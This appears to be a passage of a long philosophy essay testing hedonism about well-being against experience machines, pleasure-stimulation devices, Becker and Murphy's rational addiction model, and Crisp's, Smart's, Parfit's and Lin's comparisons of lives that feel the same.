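The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives some weight to both present and future selves. In a simplified version of his approach, suppose a biologist now rates a life of research at 9 and a life on the device at 4, but would rate the device at 20 once she had used it. Research scores 9 however the selves are weighted, because she would go on rating it at 9 if she refused the device. If both selves count equally, the device scores higher, at (4 + 20) / 2 = 12. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, the device scores lower,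 at 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.

But if a stronger device made her later self rate it at 200, her present rating would need more than 97% of the weight to keep her in the laboratory. Her later rating could therefore decide the matter just because the device was good at producing high ratings. Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people and assumes we can compare their ratings on one scale.

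### Choosing the change with open eyes

Some economists deny that there is any conflict between the earlier and later selves. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person who foresees how a drug will affect them and plans their whole life accordingly. Their underlying preferences never change. What changes is a stock of past use, which Becker and Murphy call consumption capital:

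change in stock = present use − *δ* × stock

Here *δ* is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. With a harmful drug, a larger stock of past use makes life worse and a given dose less satisfying, but it can also make an extra dose more valuable. A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. Someone who plans ahead takes the future harm into account and may still decide that the drug is worth using.

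Some versions of the model have a critical stock, below which use dies away and above which it grows. Suppose a fifth of the stock wears off each day, each daily session adds 1, and the critical level is 3. The stock is 1 after one session, 1.8 after two, 2.44 after three, 2.95 after four and 3.36 after five. A user who stopped after two sessions would have a stock of about 0.2 ten days later, but if she continued to five, she would be past the critical level.

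Becker and Murphy's planner, knowing all this, could choose the device, or refuse it if the whole life it led to looked worse, so the model doesn't predict that everyone would accept. But planners who trust their own future choices have no need to prevent themselves from taking the pills. Portenoy's patient better fits the theories that Becker and Murphy contrast with their own, in which different personalities fight for control and one of them joins Alcoholics Anonymous while it has the chance.

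*A Theory of Rational Addiction* answers the objection that addicts are often miserable by saying that people may turn to drugs because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier without them. As evidence that addicts look ahead, it cites an estimate that smoking per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier statistical support for the model is very fragile, but its own test shows that people smoke less once a state has announced a future tax rise. Smokers therefore seem to look ahead to some extent, but this doesn't show that they endorse what they foresee, since a smoker who asks his wife to hide his cigarettes is also looking ahead.

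The model also assumes that a user's underlying preferences stay the same, which would make her later verdict a better-informed version of her earlier one. Yudkowsky would dispute this assumption, because he fears that the pills would change what he cares about.

### A trial, a break and a choice

A fairer test would let people try the device and then choose whether to keep using it once its influence on them had passed. Paul accepts that a new experience poses little difficulty if it is easy to undo, because people can try it and move on. The trial would therefore need to be short enough to avoid a lasting addiction, but long enough for the novelty to wear off. Someone else would control the switch, and the volunteers would agree beforehand when to stop.

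The volunteers would then return to their ordinary lives until they had no cravings and could enjoy their work and friends again. This would come close to Mill's requirement that judges be equally able to enjoy both pleasures. Finally, they would choose, remembering both lives clearly and knowing exactly what the device did. They should be able to choose an hour on it in the evenings, as well as constant use or none, since otherwise volunteers who wanted some bliss would seem to want to give up everything else.

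Nobody has run such a trial. The nearest case Becker and Murphy mention is that of American soldiers who became addicted to drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most ended their addiction after returning home, although many did not and others became dependent on alcohol. This suggests that people can give up a powerful drug when their circumstances change. But the comparison is rough, because the veterans had also left the war and nobody had arranged for them to choose calmly between two lives.

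If Stock is right, most volunteers would go back to the device after the break and give up the activities it replaced, including those who had loved their work. If Yudkowsky is right about people like himself, many would agree that the device had felt better than anything else and still go back to the laboratory. If users had kept the device only because they craved it, they would lose interest during the break, though someone like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad to have his craving, would ask for it back.

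A volunteer who calmly chose the device would be much better evidence for premise 2 than one who had never stopped using it. Her choice still wouldn't establish premise 3, since a strong enough device could outweigh a real love of research. A volunteer who chose research while expecting less pleasure from it would be evidence against psychological hedonism, especially if she felt no dread of the device and remembered it fondly.

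Even after the break, a volunteer who had lost her cravings might care less about research than she used to. To detect this, the researchers could ask volunteers beforehand what they cared about, and compare them with a group who had spent the same time on an ordinary holiday. They would also have to count the people who declined to take part, because those most attached to their work might be the least willing to try the device.

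Yudkowsky might be one of them. If he feared addiction, a safe trial would remove that reason for refusing. He could still say he had no use for a week of unearned joy. But if he refused because he suspected that, with his memory and judgement intact, he would calmly choose the device, he would be protecting his present values from his own informed opinion.

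## Does what people would choose settle what is good for them?

Suppose someone ran that trial, and every volunteer calmly chose the device over research, friends and everything else, and had no ultimate aim except pleasure. We would still need premise 5, which says that what people ultimately want shows what is good for them, to conclude that they had chosen what was good for them. If every volunteer refused, we would need the same premise to conclude that refusing was good for them.

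The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that facts about what people value don't by themselves imply anything about what they should value. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake.

One way to connect what people would choose with what is good for them is to say that wanting something makes it good for a person. A hedonist can't accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates the question of which things are good for people from that of what makes them good. A thoroughgoing hedonist answers that only pleasure is good for people, and that its pleasantness makes it good. If pleasure were good only because people wanted it, fame would be just as good for anyone who came to want fame.

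Premise 5 is easier to defend if people's wants are treated only as evidence of what is good for them. A doctor who sees a certain rash infers measles because measles would best explain it. Similarly, if many people care about living in reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that living in reality is good for them and that they have noticed. A hedonist could make the same kind of argument if people rushed to buy Stock's pills. Either inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as habit and distrust when people refuse, or craving when they accept.

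Bramble thinks Nozick's argument can do without choices altogether. On his reading, Nozick describes the choice only to help readers see that the first of these claims is true:

1. Plugging in to the experience machine would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism about well-being implies that it would be.
3. So hedonism about well-being is false.

Someone who would refuse the machine because electrodes frighten her can still consider whether a stranger without that fear would be better off connected to it. Bramble believes that most people who consider this say no. Stevenson doubts that such answers reveal what people find valuable, and suggests that people are weighing pay-offs and trade-offs. If so, a person who says no may mean only that the machine's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

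### Four verdicts on one life

Imagine a biologist who spends forty years lying in bed with an electrode that gives her constant bliss. She knows what it does, believes nothing false and has no compulsion to use it. The main theories of well-being judge her life differently:

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Verdict on her life |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | Excellent |
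| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Good if this is what she wants |
| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one wants them | Poor, apart from any credit for pleasure |
| Hybrid | Enjoying or wanting things that are worth having | Poor, because she enjoys so little of worth |

For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its intensity and duration, so few lives would be better than forty years of bliss. Critics think this view has absurd results. Roger Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, describes a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster. The oyster's only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life holds a million units of pleasure and the oyster has one unit a day, the oyster's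 life becomes better on Bentham's view after about 2,740 years.

Crisp, who thinks philosophers have dismissed hedonism too quickly, answers that some enjoyments may be more valuable than any amount of others. Someone who has enjoyed both cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel's wit. But Crisp accepts that if an angel changed the soul's desires so that it wanted the oyster's pleasures far more strongly, a hedonist would have to call the oyster's life better for that soul. A stimulation device might change the biologist's desires in the same way, so this defence of Haydn's life wouldn't show that her research is better for her than stimulation.

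Desire theories explain more easily why a life in the experience machine would be bad for most people. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit considers a person who strongly wants not to be deceived. On what he calls the Success Theory, deception is bad for this person even if he never discovers it, because he doesn't get what he wants. Similarly, most people who want to write a novel wouldn't get what they want from the machine, because it would only make them hallucinate writing one.

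Bramble questions the common view that the experience machine is a problem for hedonists but not for desire theorists. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a minority of people want to plug in, and a standard desire theory implies that they would have better lives inside the machine. Anyone who finds it obvious that life in the machine is poor should object to that conclusion as well as to the hedonist's.

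Desire theories also have trouble with cravings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Parfit's case of a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes its user want it intensely every morning and suffer without it. Someone who took the drug daily for forty years would satisfy about 14,600 strong desires. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires seems to imply that taking the drug is good for the user, and would imply the same about an electrode that produced wanting without liking. Desire theorists can avoid this by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, which for most people doesn't include addiction, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. On either version, the electrode would still be good for the biologist if she knew all the facts and wanted to spend her life on it.

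*The Desire Machine* turns this into a counterpart of Nozick's case, in which minor brain surgery makes people want everything that actually happens. They are never frustrated, and they sink into lethargy because they have no reason to change anything. To avoid recommending the surgery, the paper proposes that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more its object is worth desiring. If someone has 10 satisfied desires with an average worth of 0.8 before the surgery, and 50 with an average worth of 0.1 afterwards, their total falls from 8 to 5. The paper concedes that this is no longer a pure desire theory, since it judges desires by a standard other than what people happen to want.

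An objective list can include knowledge and friendship whether or not anyone wants them. The usual objection is that this is elitist, because it implies that something could benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Hybrid theories avoid this objection by counting such goods only when the person wants or enjoys them. On that view, the biologist has enjoyment without anything worth enjoying, while a miserable scientist who makes great discoveries has something worth enjoying but doesn't enjoy it.

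Some hedonists have moved in the same direction. Fanciullo (2020) describes an "objective hedonism", on which the worth of what people enjoy affects how much enjoying it adds to their well-being. This would count against the electrode. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which Bramble also discusses, gives more weight to a pleasure that a person takes in something true. That lowers the value of most pleasures in the experience machine, but it might not lower the value of the biologist's pleasure at all, because she is delighted that she feels wonderful, and that is true.

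### Smart's contented electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed a life like hers in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a year before Nozick described his machine. After describing Olds and Milner's rats, Smart pictures a bald man of the future with electrodes protruding from his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He first raises the practical worry that people might neglect everything else until the human race died out. He then removes this worry by supposing that the man does his full share of work at the office or factory and comes home to a few hours of electrode use, with no bad after-effects. Smart says a pure hedonist would have to welcome a society of such people as everything we have been striving for.

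Smart has no doubt that the operator would be contented and enjoying himself, but he is unsure whether to call the operator happy. He traces this hesitation to the difference between being contented in a state and being contented at the prospect of it. A person who wants to write a book or get into a cricket team would be annoyed to hear that he must become an operator tomorrow, even if he knew he would be perfectly satisfied once he started. Smart had experienced the opposite in a cable car above a chasm. When he bought the ticket, he knew he would fervently wish he had never got in, and he did, yet he would have been annoyed if the company had refused to sell him one.

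He concludes that "happy" mainly describes a person but also partly expresses the speaker's attitude. To call the operator happy, a speaker must be contented at the thought of the operator being in that state of mind, and of enjoying it himself if he had the chance. It would still be absurd to call a man happy if he were in pain or hardly ever enjoyed himself.

If Smart is right, two people could agree on every fact about the operator and disagree about whether he is happy, without either being mistaken. Smart calls such a disagreement "simply an ultimate difference in attitude". People who refuse the device would then be expressing an attitude, whereas Nozick thought they were detecting a value. But Smart's claim is about the word "happy", and someone could grant that the operator is happy and still think his life is missing something, or refuse to call him happy while admitting that his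 life is going well.

Smart's confidence that the operator would enjoy himself also rests partly on weak evidence. He took the rats' lever-pressing as evidence that the current gave them pleasure, which later research on wanting and liking has made doubtful. He also adopts Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy oneself is to do what one wants without wanting to do anything else. By that standard, acting on a strong enough craving would count as enjoyment even if the person felt nothing from the current. Smart can stipulate that his imaginary operator feels pleasure, but the rat experiments don't show that a real operator would.

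### Two lives that feel the same

Fear and habit affect people's answers when they are asked whether they would enter a machine. Crisp avoids this by comparing two complete lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, and enjoys all of it. Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that replays P's experiences to her, so neither woman could tell from her experiences which life she was living. According to hedonism, the two lives are equally good for the women living them, a conclusion Crisp expects most people to recoil from.

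Hedonists can't easily avoid comparing two lives with identical experiences. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as the view that the lives of any two beings with identical pleasures and pains must have gone equally well. Eden Lin uses such a pair to argue against hedonism, and Weijers and Nicholls's *Freebie Problem* (2018) sets out the argument in steps. Two people have identical experiences, but one of them is in a machine and has nobody who cares about him or depends on him. According to Lin, the person outside has higher well-being. Hedonism implies that he doesn't, so Lin concludes that it is false.

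In Shelly Kagan's example, which involves no machine, a businessman dies believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. Kagan compares a version of his life in which he was right with one in which they were all deceiving him for their own gain. The two lives felt the same to him, but the first seems better.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral concerns distort these judgements. P's discoveries help other people and Q's do not, so P's life is morally better, and readers may mistake this for P being better off. Lin's stipulation about dependants doesn't remove this problem, because strangers could still benefit from what the person outside achieves. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) suggests imagining that you are the last person alive, with no duties to anyone.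 P's novel would then have no readers and her discoveries would cure nobody. If her life still seems better for her than Q's does for Q, the benefit to others can't be the reason. Some readers will probably find that the difference has shrunk, which suggests that de Lazari-Radek and Singer are partly right.

Their reply explains less about the businessman. He might employ the same people and give the same amount to charity in both versions of his life. The deceived life contains more wrongdoing, but his family and colleagues commit it.

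Another reply is that choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure when both lives contain the same amount. Suppose each life contains 100 units of pleasure, and someone is 95% sure of hedonism but thinks that if it is false, living in reality adds 10 units of value. The expected value of the real life is 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 100.5, and that of life in the machine is 100. She should choose the real life even though she is almost certain that reality adds nothing. Nearly everyone has some doubt about hedonism, so a preference for the real life shows very little about whether hedonism is true.

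This is a good objection to surveys that make people choose between equally happy lives, but it works less well against Lin. He claims that one person has higher well-being, not that it would be prudent to pick that person's life. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should pick the real life over an equally happy deceived one, in case hedonism is false, and still deny that the two people differ in well-being. So a reader who feels confident that the deceived businessman was worse off isn't just guarding against the chance that hedonism is false. To find out how much reality matters to her, we could add pleasure to the machine life. If she still thinks the real life is better when the machine offers 20 more units of pleasure, she must think that reality is worth more than 20 units.

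### Valuing reality and valuing pleasure more

These comparisons don't imply that a real life is always better. On Rowland's Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, enough pleasure can outweigh the value of living in reality. His example is a person who is alone and in constant pain, achieves nothing, and can escape only by entering the machine.

Suppose a real life contains 60 units of pleasure and being real adds the equivalent of 10 more, while a life in the machine contains 100. The machine is then better for the person, by 100 to 70, even though they lose the 10 units that being real added. If the real life had contained 95 units of pleasure, its total would have been 105 and they would have been better off staying out. Rowland's respondents, who overwhelmingly preferred reality when happiness was equal, could consistently accept both results.

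This limits what premise 5 could establish even if people always chose what was best for them. Their choices would show which life was better for them overall, but not which things in either life were good for them. If a patient in severe pain chose a lifetime of stimulation and chose correctly, friendship and knowledge might still have been good for her, though not good enough to make up for the pain.

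### Wholes and their parts

Rowland's view is easiest to express as a sum, but some critics of hedonism, including Yudkowsky, think that enjoyment and its object are valuable together. On their view, the two would form what G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. One of Moore's examples combines the appreciation of beauty with the existence of the beautiful thing.

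Crisp considers this objection using the example of a reader who enjoys Jane Austen's syntax. Her appreciation of the syntax might make her enjoyment more valuable, even if the appreciation would be worthless without enjoyment. Crisp replies that enjoyable appreciation may well be good for her, but only because of the enjoyment. He asks why appreciation can't add value on its own if it can add value alongside enjoyment.

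To show that it can't, Crisp describes a third woman, R. Her life is like P's, but without any pleasure or suffering. She still writes the great novel and makes the discoveries, perhaps out of duty. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for R. Many people will agree, and the case is awkward for anyone who puts achievement on an objective list.

It is much less awkward for Moore. If a part can be worthless alone and still improve a whole, achievement without pleasure may do nothing for R, while the same achievement makes P's life better than Q's. A hybrid theorist can therefore agree with the hedonist about R and disagree about the biologist with the electrode. R's case shows that achievement may be worth nothing without pleasure, but not that pleasure is worth as much without achievement as with it.

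### Do people value achievement only because it was useful?

Hedonists can also offer a debunking argument, which explains why people have the intuition in a way that gives no reason to think it is true. Smart, for example, imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is delighted by the false belief that others are being tortured. He thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose inhabitant grieves over the same illusion. He argues that people recoil from the deluded sadist because real sadists do harm, although this one can't hurt anybody. Similarly, he says, people who had received an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese as children would find cheese disgusting.

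Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation of why people value achievement. Successful hunters probably received more food and other goods, along with esteem and status, so caring about success was an advantage. According to Bramble, Crisp also argues that people who valued honesty and authenticity were harder to deceive and understood the world better. These attitudes still help people enjoy themselves, as Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism implies. Silverstein explains the desire for reality in a similar way, but Crisp relies on evolution as well as each person's own experience.

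Crisp adds that achievement looks less important from a wider perspective, since writing *War and Peace* is a small thing compared with creating a universe. He also wonders why, if the value lies in fulfilling one's potential, Mozart's achievements should count for more than those of a mouse that excels by the standards of mice. He thinks pleasure doesn't depend on perspective in this way. But Mozart may have achieved more than the mouse, and his achievement isn't worthless just because something greater exists.

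Bramble, who has defended hedonism himself, finds the evolutionary explanation incomplete. If ancestors who wanted to achieve things had more children, that explains why people want to achieve things, but not yet why they think achievement is good for everyone who has it, including strangers. He also finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best for a person, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. If he is right about himself, his intuition can't come from that desire.

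Crisp also asks which intuitions about well-being would survive. He admits that evolution explains people's interest in pleasure too, but he thinks its value is less open to doubt because everyone has always sought it, while some cultures seem to have cared little about individual achievement. That doesn't exempt pleasure from doubt, since evolution could have given everyone the same mistaken belief. A hedonist could better argue that anyone with a toothache can tell directly that it's bad, without relying on an inherited opinion. This is plausible for pain and pleasure, but it doesn't show that nothing else matters.

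Debunking also weakens the argument from direct stimulation. If people want reality only because wanting it used to be useful, their wants are poor evidence of what is good for them. A hedonist who says this can't cite people queuing for Stock's pills as evidence that bliss is good for them, because evolution shaped the reward system for survival too. Hedonism about well-being might still be true, but its defenders would need to support it without premise 5.

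### Is the machine the real objection?

Crisp has come to think that Nozick's example distracts from the main issue. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a more sophisticated machine that connects many people to one shared virtual world, where they make choices, become friends and achieve things. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro involves as much planning, skill and risk as climbing the one in Tanzania. If friendship and achievement are good for people, Crisp sees no obvious reason why they should be worth less in that world. He concludes that the problem with hedonism, if it has one, is that it leaves out values other than pleasantness, and that philosophers had been making this point for thousands of years before Nozick's example.

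A commenter replies that Nozick's example is about truth. Someone in the shared world could know where she was and have true beliefs about her friends there, whereas someone in Nozick's tank is wrong about nearly everything. Crisp answers that we can argue for the value of knowledge without imagining a machine, by comparing two people who have equally pleasant lives but know very different amounts.

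Smart's operator is useful here because his electrodes give him pleasure without a virtual world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kelly Inglis surveyed people at a Chinese university about a similar case and published the results in 2021. She described a world where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin. Only 5.3% of the participants called this a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis takes the result as evidence against hedonism about well-being. But her question was about everyone's future, so it invites moral judgements, and some participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting. A person could also think each user had an excellent life and still regret that nobody was left to write a book or climb a mountain.
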